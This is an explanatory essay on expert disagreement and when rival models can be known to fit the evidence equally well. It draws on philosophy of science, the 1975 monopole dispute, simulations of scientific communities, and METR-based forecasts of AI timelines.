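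Fleisher thinks that researchers may assert a theory without believing it when they are advocating it, because they expect colleagues to challenge the assertion and the debate is useful. Reports of evidence must meet a higher standard. If a biologist reports the result of a DNA test, her colleagues will add it to what they know and build on it. On this view, A could assert M1 at a conference while having a credence of 0.5 in it, but she would have to meet the higher standard to assert that M1 and M2 fit the data equally well.

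Some philosophers find this insincere. Plakias argues that authors needn't believe what they publish, while others argue that they must. Fleisher replies in *A Defense of Endorsement* that such assertions can be sincere because they don't deceive anyone. The reply works for colleagues who know how researchers argue about unsettled questions, but less well for newspaper readers, who may take an unqualified claim that dogs have two origins as a scientific finding.

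The risk is greater when experts give advice. Fleisher holds that policymakers should usually defer to experts, but this is a good rule only if the experts tell them how probable things are. According to *Is Scientific Theory Commitment Doxastic or Practical* (2003), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought that scientists should give society probabilities for hypotheses without favouring any. Jeffrey's rule suits advice, though it would be too strict for a research seminar.

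Suppose A endorses M1 but now has a credence of 0.5 in it, and someone asks her whether to spend 5 units on a precaution that would prevent a loss of 10 if an event happened. The precaution is worth buying if one's credence in the event is above 0.5. M1 gives the event a probability of 0.7, so if A advised as an advocate of M1, she would recommend the precaution. But her own credence in the event is 0.40, so she should recommend against it. She can still mention M1's figure if she makes clear that it comes from one of two models that fit the evidence equally well and that her own figure is lower.

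Acceptance doesn't permit A to do any more than endorsement does. Elgin restricts it to reasoning and acting when the aim is to find something out, and someone deciding whether to buy a precaution usually has other aims. Kelp and Douven do permit belief, so on their view A could sincerely say that she believes M1. But they permit it because it benefits science, and that doesn't help a client who loses money because A kept a credence she would otherwise have revised.

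Healthcare experts who have to agree on their advice sometimes use the Delphi method, in which a panel works through its disagreements until it reaches a consensus. Lalumera (2015), in *Overcoming Expert Disagreement In A Delphi Process*, argues that acceptance explains what happens on these panels better than belief does. If so, a unanimous recommendation may show what the members were willing to sign but little about how confident each of them was.

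### Simulated scientists

In a computer simulation that Kevin Zollman published in 2010, scientists choose between two theories much as gamblers choose between two slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. They play the machine they think is better and share their results. An unlucky run on the better machine can persuade everyone to abandon it, and then nobody collects the data that would reveal the mistake. As Cocchiaro and Trpin report, Zollman found that scientists who resist strong evidence against their favourite theory prolong disagreement, which prevents the group from agreeing too soon on the wrong theory.

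Justin and colleagues adapt Zollman's model to study holding steady against a peer's opinion, which is different from resisting evidence. One of their machines pays out 50.1% of the time and the other 50%. In each round, every scientist plays one machine 1,000 times and shares the results with everyone else. The difference between the machines is so small that after 1,000 plays of each, the worse one would be ahead nearly half the time. Groups have 3 to 12 members, and each simulation lasts 10,000 rounds. A simulation succeeds if every member is playing the better machine at the end. Justin and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings.

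All the scientists learn from the shared data, but they respond differently to each other's opinions. Steadfast scientists ignore those opinions. Some conciliators average their estimates with everyone else's. Others keep their estimates but hold them less firmly, so new data can change them more easily.

The effect of conciliation depends on how scientists decide what to test. If they always play the machine they think is better, groups of conciliators succeed significantly less often than steadfast groups, because conciliators soon agree and all play the same machine. Suppose bad luck has left them with an estimate of 0.499 for the better machine and 0.500 for the worse one. They will play the worse machine again, which will only confirm that it pays out half the time, and they may never discover that they have underestimated the better one.

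The disadvantage disappears if scientists occasionally test the machine they think is worse. When Justin and colleagues gave each scientist a 0.5% chance per round of doing this, conciliators and steadfast scientists did equally well. For a group of ten, that chance adds up to about 500 such tests over the whole simulation, each consisting of 1,000 plays.

Under a third rule, scientists stay with their current machine until the other has looked better for a set number of rounds. With a delay of 10 rounds, both conciliatory and steadfast groups do better than when they switch immediately, but steadfast groups still have an advantage. With a delay of 50, groups of ten conciliators succeed 93.1% of the time and steadfast groups 95.7%, and longer delays narrow the gap further.

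A group needs some members to keep testing the less popular option, and steadfast credences are only one way to arrange this. For A and B, this supports a division of labour more than keeping their credences at 0.8 and 0.2. They could both move to 0.5 and agree that A will keep testing M1 and B will keep testing M2. This arrangement is worthwhile only if further tests could tell the models apart, which they could not do if M1 and M2 would also fit all future evidence equally well.

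The simulation can't show what A's credence should be, because it measures what a group ends up testing, and a policy that helps the group may make some members' credences less accurate along the way. It also leaves out the main reason for conciliating. The scientists' initial opinions about both machines are random draws from the same range, so before any data come in, a colleague's preference is right only half the time, which corresponds to an r of 0.5 in the earlier calculation. Since everyone shares their data, a colleague's later opinion adds only the influence of those random draws. The steadfast scientists therefore lose no evidence by ignoring their colleagues, but A would lose some by ignoring B if experts with B's outlook have usually been right.

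Simulations with different designs give different results. In Douven's own 2010 simulation, scientists receive a noisy signal of the true value of some quantity. Steadfast scientists get fairly close to the truth sooner, while conciliators take longer but end up closer. Justin and colleagues find almost the reverse when scientists test only their favourite machine: conciliators who average their estimates converge faster but are less accurate. They object that Douven's result depends heavily on how much weight his scientists give to the latest signal, and that he had little basis for the weights he chose.

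Rogier De Langhe's 2013 simulation is closer to a dispute about priors. The simulated scientists study the same problem but follow different methodological principles, as Marxist and neoclassical economists do. Justin and colleagues set the simulation aside as a departure from the debate about peers. But A and B may also follow different methodological principles, if their priors differ because one values simplicity and the other values a detailed mechanism.

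### What scientists say they do

For *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement* (2018), Beebe, Baghramian and colleagues surveyed 3,367 people in early 2017. They recruited 457 climate scientists, 200 climate policy experts and 99 astrophysicists who study cosmic rays, mostly through professional mailing lists. For comparison, they recruited 697 undergraduates in Dublin and 1,914 graduates of the University at Buffalo. The astrophysicists answered questions about cosmic rays and everyone else about climate change. Each person received one of two questionnaires, one of which asked how people respond to disagreement. The table gives average answers on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree).

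| Statement | Climate scientists | Policy experts | Astrophysicists | Undergraduates | Graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally well-informed experts might reasonably draw different conclusions from the same data | 3.6 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| When equally well-informed people disagree with me, I sometimes become less confident | 3.6 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| When an expert rejects the dominant view, I usually wonder how well informed they are | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
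| Disagreement can be good for the field | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.4 | 4.8 |

Only the astrophysicists tended to agree that disagreement sometimes makes them less confident. The climate scientists were the least willing to accept that experts could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same data. Beebe and colleagues warn against reading these results as a general attitude to disagreement. Climate scientists often face pundits who pose as experts, and might be more willing to revise their views on a less political subject. Cosmic ray researchers have large gaps in their data, which may make them more tolerant of unusual views.

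The two comparison groups thought climate scientists disagreed with each other more than the climate scientists thought they did, and gave more weight to political ideology and financial incentives as causes of the disagreement. These groups consist of students and graduates, so they are a poor guide to what the wider public thinks.

People in the survey who accepted that experts could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same data were slightly more likely to say that disagreement lowers their confidence (a correlation of 0.18), even though this view, permissivism, is often used to argue for steadfastness. They were also less likely to doubt that a dissenting expert was well informed (−0.20). The correlations are weak but make psychological sense, since it is easier to dismiss a colleague if you think that only one conclusion is reasonable and that you have reached it.

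People who said that disagreement lowers their confidence were also more likely to think disagreement is good for their field (0.23). These attitudes are consistent for scientists who can lower a credence without abandoning a line of research, though Beebe and colleagues didn't ask whether these people had continued their own research.

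## When can anyone know that two models fit equally well?

A and B know that their models fit the evidence equally well only because the example sets the Bayes factor at 1. Real experts have to establish that the fit is equal, and they can easily mistake a weaker fact for equal fit, such as that neither model has failed yet.

### Permanent and temporary ties

*Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues* (Tulodziecki, 2025) distinguishes permanent from temporary equivalence. Two theories are permanently equivalent if no possible evidence could favour either, and temporarily equivalent if such evidence could exist but nobody has it yet.

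Some interpretations of quantum mechanics are arguably permanently equivalent. Physicists agree on how to calculate the probability of each possible result of a measurement, but not on what happens during the measurement. On the many-worlds interpretation, every possible result occurs, each in its own branch of the universe. On the pilot-wave interpretation, only one result occurs, and the exact positions of the particles determine which. In their standard forms, the two interpretations give the same probabilities as each other for all results, so no experiment could favour either. Physicists can show this from the equations without waiting for data, so this is an unusually clear case in which people can know that two models fit equally well.

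The tie between the particle and wave theories of light was temporary. Newton thought light consisted of tiny particles, and Huygens thought it was a wave. Both theories could explain refraction, the bending of light as it enters water or glass. The tie lasted until the early nineteenth century, when an experiment revealed a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a small disc, as the wave theory had predicted.

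The tie between A's and B's models can't be permanent, because M1 and M2 give different probabilities, 0.7 and 0.1, to an observable event. If the event happens by the set date, the Bayes factor is 7 in favour of M1, and B's credence in M1 should rise from 0.2 to 0.64. If it doesn't happen, the Bayes factor is 1/3, and A's credence in M1 should fall from 0.8 to 0.57. Any two models that give different probabilities for such an event will differ in fit once the date has passed, so equal fit is always temporary for forecasters, though it may last until the forecast is no longer useful.

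Norton (2019), in *The Uniqueness of Domain-Specific Inductive Logics*, doubts that science contains any permanent ties between theories that matter. He argues that if two theories make different factual claims, either some possible observation could distinguish them or the difference lies outside empirical science. If someone can prove that two theories have the same observable consequences, they may be one theory in two forms. In the early seventeenth century, astronomers could turn Copernicus's system, with the sun at rest, into Tycho Brahe's, with the earth at rest, by subtracting the earth's motion from everything else's. This left all the relative motions the same, so the two systems didn't differ as descriptions of relative positions. They differed once physicists asked what forces act between the bodies, and Newton's physics favoured Copernicus.

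This argument is less convincing for quantum mechanics. A universe with countless branches seems to differ from one without them, even if nobody could tell which they were in. Norton can reply that the question lies outside empirical science, but two physicists could still have different credences about it.

Norton also argues that temporary ties tend to break. On his account, scientists use established facts to justify further inferences, so a theory with a small lead supports more inferences, which strengthen it, while its rival needs more and more repairs. One of his examples is the contest between the big bang theory and the steady state theory, on which the universe has no beginning and always looks much the same. In 1965 Penzias and Wilson announced that they had detected background radiation from space. They had measured only one wavelength, and nobody could confirm that the radiation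 had the form the big bang theory required without measuring many more, though textbooks often treat the discovery as the end of the steady state theory. A NASA satellite launched in 1989 made the conclusive measurements. Before then, steady state theorists tried to explain the radiation in other ways, for example by proposing that iron whiskers in space had absorbed starlight and re-emitted it.

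That contest took about three decades to settle. Norton's main examples also come from disputes that ended, and he accepts that a tie may last if a science never matures. He allows that historical sciences such as archaeology may be an exception, since a site may not contain enough evidence to answer a question. His argument also assumes that scientists keep exploring the evidence. The simulated scientists who only played their favourite machine did not do this. An expert can reasonably expect a tie to break without knowing when it will break or which model the evidence will favour.

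### Compatible with the data, or equally well supported?

People sometimes argue that every theory must have rivals that fit the evidence equally well, because a determined person can reconcile any theory with any evidence. The philosopher W. V. Quine gave the best-known version. Scientists need background assumptions to derive a prediction from a theory, so when the prediction fails, they can always blame an assumption and keep the theory.

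In *Demystifying Underdetermination*, Laudan replies that this makes the theory compatible with the evidence but does not make it equally well supported. If scientists drop an assumption without replacing it, they also lose whatever else it helped them explain or predict, and so lose some of their reasons for accepting the theory. He distinguishes four relations that Quine's argument conflates: a theory may be compatible with the evidence, entail it, explain it, or be supported by it.

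Two models can both be compatible with the evidence without fitting it equally well. Ten heads in a row is compatible with a fair coin and with a two-headed coin, but its probability is 1 in 1,024 with the fair coin and 1 with the two-headed coin. The Bayes factor is therefore 1,024 in favor of the two-headed coin.

Two theories that both entail the evidence fit it equally well, like the two baskets of fruit that cost $10, but the evidence may support one much more than the other. Norton compares standard geology with the theory that the earth came into existence five minutes ago, complete with fossils. The second theory offers no reason to prefer five minutes to ten. But because both theories entail the fossils, Bayesians can separate them only by their priors, which Norton counts against Bayesianism.

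Laudan also separates two claims about underdetermination. The weaker is that every theory has at least one equally well-supported rival, which he thinks may be true, although Quine never showed it. The stronger is that all of a theory's rivals are as well supported as it is, so that the evidence would favour a round earth no more than a flat one. Only the weaker claim is plausible, and it doesn't help A and B, because even if M1 has some equally good rival, that rival may not be M2. They would have to compare those two models in particular.

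### The monopole dispute

Cocchiaro and Trpin use the 1975 monopole dispute as an example of underdetermination, relying on the sociologists' claim that the data fitted both theories equally well. But the physicists' papers suggest the two sides never agreed on which data the theories had to fit.

In September 1973, an unusual particle passed through a stack of detectors carried by a balloon over Sioux City, Iowa. The stack was mostly sheets of Lexan, a plastic that chemicals etch faster where a heavy charged particle has damaged it. Physicists can use the etching speed to estimate how strongly the particle ionised the plastic, or knocked electrons out of its atoms. This particle ionised it heavily and at a nearly constant rate, which matched the theory of magnetic monopoles. Marks in a layer of photographic emulsion suggested that the particle was travelling at about half the speed of light.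 *Status of the evidence for a magnetic monopole* explains that a nucleus at that speed would have ionised the material at a rate that changed dramatically along its path. Price, Osborne and colleagues (1975) concluded in *Evidence for Detection of a Moving Magnetic Monopole* that the facts "strongly favor" a monopole.

Alvarez presented a rival explanation two days after the claim appeared in print. According to Physics Today's *Mixed reception for magnetic monopole announcement*, he proposed that the particle was a platinum nucleus that had broken up inside the stack. A nucleus ionises more strongly as it slows down and less strongly when it loses charge, so a break-up at the right point could keep its ionisation rate roughly level. His questions also led Price's group to discover that they had reported about twice the true thickness for part of the stack. Price replied that a saw-toothed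 line was much less likely to fit all the points than a straight one. He also complained that Alvarez had left out 20 of the 58 Lexan measurements and rejected all the emulsion data. Alvarez said his explanation fitted all the Lexan measurements.

Hagstrom (1978), in *Analysis of an Interesting Cosmic Ray Event*, points out that each of the other critics also had to reject some of what Price's group had reported in order to make a nucleus fit.

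Price's group then lowered its estimate of the particle's charge divided by its speed from 137 to 114, because the Lexan on this flight lacked a dye that earlier batches had contained. The original figure had been part of the case for a monopole, since theory gave the same number. In Price, Shirk and colleagues (1978), *Further Measurements and Reassessment of the Magnetic-Monopole Candidate*, the group admitted that it had "mistakenly claimed" that only a monopole could explain the data, and accepted that a nucleus that broke up could account for the Lexan measurements. But it still thought that the emulsion ruled out every known nucleus, because the particle had knocked out too few high-energy electrons. A monopole didn't fit all the data either. That left more exotic candidates, such as a nucleus of antimatter, and the group said that nobody could identify the particle until someone found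 more like it.

A nucleus was a serious rival to the monopole on the Lexan data alone. Price's group eventually thought that neither original theory fitted the data with the emulsion included. Hagstrom left out the emulsion data because the group hadn't published them. He thought that many ordinary nuclei could explain the remaining data, and he doubted that the particle was a monopole.

The two theories could have fitted the balloon track equally well but differed in how well they fitted the other evidence both sides had, which included earlier searches for monopoles. Ross (1976), in *Experimental Searches for Magnetic Monopoles*, reviewed those searches, including one in moon rock on which he had worked with Alvarez. If monopoles were as common as this one track implied, a sample of obsidian, a volcanic glass, should have contained about 8,000 tracks, but it contained none. Taking the searches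 at face value, Ross put the odds against a monopole at more than 8,000 to 1. Price questioned whether obsidian would register such a particle. Ross calculated that the odds could be as low as 8 to 1 if Price was right and an argument from the galaxy's magnetic field also failed. Even then, someone who thought the balloon data fitted both theories equally well, and who would have given them even odds without the searches, should have had a credence of only about 0.11 in the monopole.

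### A small gap now and a large one later

Two models can also fit all the evidence almost equally well because they have hardly begun to differ. Suppose a quantity has been doubling every year. One expert expects it to go on doubling. Another expects it to follow a logistic curve, which starts out like exponential growth but levels off at a ceiling. If the exponential has reached a fraction x of the ceiling, a logistic curve with the same early growth has reached:

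x / (1 + x)

| Exponential, as a share of the ceiling | Logistic curve, as a share of the ceiling | How far the logistic curve is below the exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% | 1% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 20% | 16.7% | 17% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 400% | 80% | 80% |

The exponential takes 4.3 years to go from 5% of the ceiling to 100%, and in that time the gap grows from less than 5% to 50%. The first expert predicts that, counting from the 5% mark, the quantity will reach 80% of the ceiling in 4 years and the ceiling itself in 4.3. The second predicts that it will take 6.3 years to reach 80% and will never reach the ceiling.

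Early measurements do little to distinguish the two models. Suppose that measurement errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of about 10% of the exponential's value. A measurement at the 5% mark that falls exactly on the logistic curve favours the logistic model by a Bayes factor of only about 1.1. A measurement that falls exactly on that curve when the exponential reaches the ceiling favours it by a factor of more than 250,000. The early data fit both models because they predict nearly the same values early on, so the equal fit is no reason to expect the models to be equally accurate later.

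The second expert also has to say where the ceiling is. If she is free to raise it whenever growth continues, she can fit a logistic curve to almost any run of exponential growth, and she will learn very little from the fit.

### The price of flexibility

Norton's account of Mercury shows how differently two theories can fit the same observation. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit departs slightly from what Newton's theory predicts. Some proposed changing the exponent in his law of gravity. They could choose one that matched Mercury's orbit, but it then failed for the other planets. Others proposed unseen matter near the sun, first a planet they called Vulcan and later a cloud of dust. Einstein's general theory of relativity had no adjustable parameters, so it allowed only one orbit for Mercury, which was the right one.

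A properly calculated Bayes factor reflects this difference. Suppose a result must fall into one of ten bands. A rigid model gives band 7 a probability of 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 evenly among the other nine. A flexible model has a parameter with ten settings, one for each band, and gives a probability of 0.9 to the band that matches the setting. Before the result comes in, nobody has any reason to prefer one setting to another. The result falls into band 7.

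If the flexible model's supporters now turn the dial to 7, their model also gives the result a probability of 0.9, and the two models seem to fit equally well. But they chose that setting because they had seen the result. The probability that the model gave beforehand is an average over all ten settings:

(1/10 × 0.9) + (9/10 × 0.011) ≈ 0.10

The Bayes factor is therefore 0.9/0.10, or 9, in favour of the rigid model. But if the result had fallen into any other band, the Bayes factor would have been 9 against the rigid model.

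If M1 were the rigid model and A and B had compared only the best setting of each model, they would have wrongly believed they knew that the models fit equally well. Using the correct Bayes factor, B would raise their credence in M1 from 0.2 to 0.69 and in the event from 0.22 to 0.52.

The size of the penalty depends on how plausible each setting was beforehand. If the flexible model's supporters had good reason to give setting 7 a probability of 0.5 in advance, the Bayes factor would be only about 2. Experts who disagree about these prior probabilities will also disagree about the Bayes factor, so a comparison of fit that looks neutral can depend on disputed priors.

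They can avoid much of this argument by making definite predictions in advance. Whether a result is a good test of a theory depends on whether anyone could have adjusted the theory to match it, and an earlier public prediction is the easiest way to show that nobody did. Laudan reports Karl Popper's view that a result is a good test of a theory that predicted it, but no test of a theory that someone produced once the result was known. This is too strict, since Mercury's orbit was good evidence for Einstein's theory although astronomers had known about it for decades.

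Both sides of the monopole dispute could adjust their theories to fit the data. A physicist who assumes that a nucleus broke up can choose where it broke up and how much charge it lost, and can add more break-ups if one isn't enough. Price and colleagues calculated that a nucleus travelling at 60% of the speed of light would have had to break up at least eight times to fit the Lexan data, with a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁷. But when their own estimate fell from 137 to 114, they kept the monopole hypothesis for a while because a new calculation suggested that a slow monopole would ionise less strongly than a fast one. Tulodziecki notes that people can keep two theories tied indefinitely if they modify the losing one every time new evidence counts against it.

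Price did announce some tests in advance. The Lexan sheets had spent four months in storage at sea level, next to other pieces that the group hadn't etched yet. If the track continued into those pieces, the particle must have arrived during storage, and no heavy nucleus could have got through the atmosphere to sea level. Price thought that finding such a track would prove that the particle was a monopole, while not finding one would prove nothing. But if finding a track would have favoured the monopole, not finding one had to count at least slightly against it.

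### A checklist for known equal fit

The checklist below is this report's own proposal for applying the known-adequacy condition to real disputes. Two experts should claim to know that their models fit equally well only if they meet all six requirements.

1. They dispute the same claim. In an example of Quine's that Laudan criticises, someone keeps the claim that there are brick houses on Elm Street by using the name "Elm Street" for Oak Street. Forecasters can do much the same by redefining an event as its date approaches.
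2. They share the evidence, and agree on which measurements to leave out. Price and Alvarez did not.
3. Both models gave definite predictions before the result was in. A model can also qualify if nobody could have adjusted it to match the result.
4. The comparison penalises flexibility. The experts average each model's fit over all the settings that it allowed in advance, instead of using the best one.
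5. Both experts accept the measure of fit. Suppose one model is wrong by 2 units on each of four measurements, while another is wrong by 4 on one of them and exactly right on the rest. They tie if the experts add up the squared errors, which come to 16 for each model. If the experts add up the plain errors, the totals are 8 and 4.
6. The evidence bears on the range in dispute. Data from below 5% of a possible ceiling are nearly useless for deciding whether growth will stop there.

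A and B could know that the Bayes factor is 1 without meeting the last requirement, because two models that make the same predictions about the past must fit past data equally well. But A and B would then have no evidence that either model is adequate where the models differ.

Failing to find a difference is also not the same as finding equality. Suppose a coin is fair in one model and lands heads 60% of the time in another. After 6 heads in 11 tosses, the Bayes factor is within about 2% of 1. If one of the models is right, 1,100 tosses would almost certainly favour it overwhelmingly. The early tie is real, but it comes from a lack of data, as does the tie between any two models that nobody has tested.

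Experts can seldom show that a Bayes factor is exactly 1, except in cases like quantum mechanics, where physicists can prove that two theories make the same predictions. But they can decide in advance how far from 1 the factor would have to be to matter, and then show that it is closer than that. If A and B know only that the factor is between 1/4 and 4, A's credence in the event could reasonably be anything from 0.40 to 0.66, and they are far from knowing that the models fit equally well. If they can narrow the range to between 0.9 and 1.1, her credence should be between 0.57 and 0.59, and the fit is close enough to equal for most decisions.

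## Do rival models of AI timelines fit the record equally well?

Forecasts of advanced AI can look decades apart when they are for different events. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, updated its forecasts in April and August 2026. In April, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" was mid-2028. That spring, the median expert on a Forecasting Research Institute panel expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050.

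### Two dates for two events

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, define the arrival of the automated coder as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo had brought his median for its arrival forward from late 2029, and Lifland his from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because coding systems had improved faster than they expected. They make separate forecasts for an AI that can match or beat the best human experts at almost every kind of mental work, which is closer to what most people mean by AGI.

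The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI that could replace every programmer at an AI company would still fail this test if it fell short of the standard in law.

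The forecasts also rest on different conditions. The panel gave a median probability of 80% that most panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Its date of 2050 assumes this happens. If one forecaster held both views, her credence in AGI by 2050 would be 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.40, and her unconditional median would be around 2057. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say their dates assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. They admit they were unclear about this before. Dropping the condition would make their dates later too.

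The panel's question is also about what panellists will say, and a forecast of what other people will conclude is not the same as the probability that the event will happen. Similar wording caused an error on this point in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which the institute later revised.

Both groups have views on one common measure, the length of software task, in human working time, that AI can complete with 80% reliability. It stood at 1.5 hours when the panel's survey opened in April 2026. The median expert expected it to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) by 2028. Kokotajlo thought such horizons were doubling every 4 months, a rate that would take 1.5 hours to eight in about ten months, by February 2027. That is roughly three years before the median expert's date, so a large part of the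 22-year gap comes from comparing different events.

The remaining gap is a real disagreement. The median expert forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling time of about 7 months. Eight hours is only 1.2 doublings more, yet the experts' median date for reaching it was 2030. Unless the two medians reflect the views of different experts, the experts expected progress to slow sharply after 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 3 hours and 6 minutes.

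### How METR measures a time horizon

These figures come from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. METR collects software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and pays skilled people to do them or estimates how long they would take. It then has each AI model attempt every task several times, and fits a curve for the model's chance of success at a task that takes a person time t:

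chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because the chance of success is one half when t equals h. The slope β determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). With a slope of 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 1.2 hours.

A horizon of 12 hours refers to how long tasks take people. AI systems usually finish much faster, so it doesn't mean that the model can work alone for 12 hours. It also doesn't mean that the model can do half of what an employee does in that time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and that the people who set the times are closer to new hires than to staff who know the project.

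METR then plots horizons against release dates. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025, a 50% horizon of 320 minutes (95% interval 170 to 729). It also gives three doubling times, depending on where the trend line starts. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or five doublings from 320 minutes. The table shows when each trend reaches a one-month horizon, starting from Opus 4.5's central estimate and from each end of the interval.

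| Trend fitted since | Doubling time | From 170 minutes | From 320 minutes | From 729 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | May 2027 | February 2027 | October 2026 |
| 2023 | 131 days | January 2028 | September 2027 | April 2027 |
| 2019 | 196 days | January 2029 | July 2028 | December 2027 |

The choice of starting year moves the central date by 17 months. The three trends also aren't rival explanations of the same data. Someone who uses the 89-day figure leaves out every model from before 2024, while someone who uses the 196-day figure thinks the early models still help predict the future pace. *METR Time Horizons* accepts the fast recent trend but predicts a return to a slower one in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizeable share of computing power and can no longer grow so quickly. That prediction comes from a theory about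 the cause of the speed-up, and the horizon data can't confirm it yet.

Later measurements have mostly fit the faster trends better. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Starting from Opus 4.5, the 89-day trend had predicted 9.4 hours for that date and the 196-day trend 6.9 hours, so both were too low, the slower one by more. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster who now works at METR describes basing a forecast on the slower long-run pace and finding it much too conservative a month later. Starting from Opus 4.6, the horizon would reach a month-long task in May 2027 on Kokotajlo's 4-month doubling time and in February 2028 on the 196-day trend.

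The result for one new AI model is still weak evidence about the trend. If each measured horizon could be off by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the result for Opus 4.6 favours the 89-day trend over the 196-day one by a Bayes factor of only about 1.6. The errors are probably not independent, since every model attempts the same tasks. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) notes that this makes comparisons between models somewhat more precise than the individual horizons.

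### A ruler that is too short

The main problem is the lack of data on long tasks. METR's suite has about 230 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for only five of those 31. No task in the suite would take more than 30 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and the month-long task in the table is ten times that length.

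Near the edge of the suite, the answer depends heavily on how one analyses the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) begins with a mistake that METR had just fixed, a term in the fitting procedure that had raised recent models' horizons by making every curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered them by up to 20%. The note then tries other reasonable choices on Opus 4.6:

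- If every task under 15 minutes counts as a success, its horizon falls from 12 hours to 9. The model has done better and scored worse, because a few failures on easy tasks had been flattening its curve.
- Without the tasks that are publicly available, it falls to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Most other models change by 5–10%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks.
- A rough correction for errors in the human times lowers it by 25–40%, though METR can't rule out that the right correction is zero.

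METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any of these, and that reasonable alternatives mostly stay inside the published intervals. Halving a horizon delays a forecast by only one doubling time. But these corrections lower the horizons of the newest models most, so they also lengthen the estimated doubling time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025. Going from there to 12 hours in a year implies a doubling time of 97 days, while going to 7 hours and 11 minutes implies 122 days. Some of the recent acceleration could therefore come from measuring the latest models with too few long tasks.

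### Four curves through the same points

The closest case to known equal fit in this debate comes from a statistical reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. It fits four growth curves to METR's data and scores each on how well it predicts results held out of the fit, so a curve can't score well merely by being flexible. The four scores are close, and the curves are almost equally well calibrated, but they give very different dates for reaching a horizon of 125 years, one candidate threshold for the automated coder.

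| Shape of growth | Mean date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic (accelerating) | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Saturating | almost never | |

The reanalysis says of the choice between them, "Your priors rule here." It also fits a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. The data barely changed the probabilities for that date, much as a Bayes factor of 1 leaves A's and B's odds on M1 unchanged.

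Even so, this does not show that the curves fit equally well. Their scores differ by up to about 6 points on a logarithmic scale, which at face value favours the better curve by a factor of about 400. The difference is negligible only if the uncertainty in the scores is at least as large, in which case nobody has found a difference yet. Including METR's older data reduces the largest difference to about 3 points, or a factor of 20.

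Other analysts don't accept that the curves fit equally well. METR reports that for models released from 2019 to March 2025, an exponential fits much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejects a curve that levels off because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and because small changes in early data can move the ceiling enormously. That is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, but not a reason to think there is none, as the earlier logistic example showed. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that METR is measuring the wrong thing, because people also fail more often at longer tasks. It compares AI with human reliability at each task length, and on that measure finds hyperbolic growth more likely.

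The models disagree even about current time horizons. For 80% reliability, the reanalysis puts horizons at about a tenth of METR's estimates, because hard tasks of a given length pull the average down. In the comments on the reanalysis, a statistician who works with METR reports that his own model of the data put them at about twice METR's estimates.

### titotal's critique

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its pace was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but it was never a median forecast for the whole team. A set of quantitative models accompanied the story. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, June 2025), by a pseudonymous computational physicist, criticized one of them in detail,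 mainly for the way it extended METR's trend.

The forecasters gave about 40% of their probability to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6. The total for infinitely many doublings is finite:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months regardless of its starting length, so it passes any threshold for a superhuman coder (a somewhat stronger milestone than the automated coder) by then. When a Reddit user cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's median arrival date moved to 2035, but its most likely date was still in 2026. The 10% figure is one of the most influential numbers in the model, but titotal found no argument for that value and no uncertainty around it in the original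 version.

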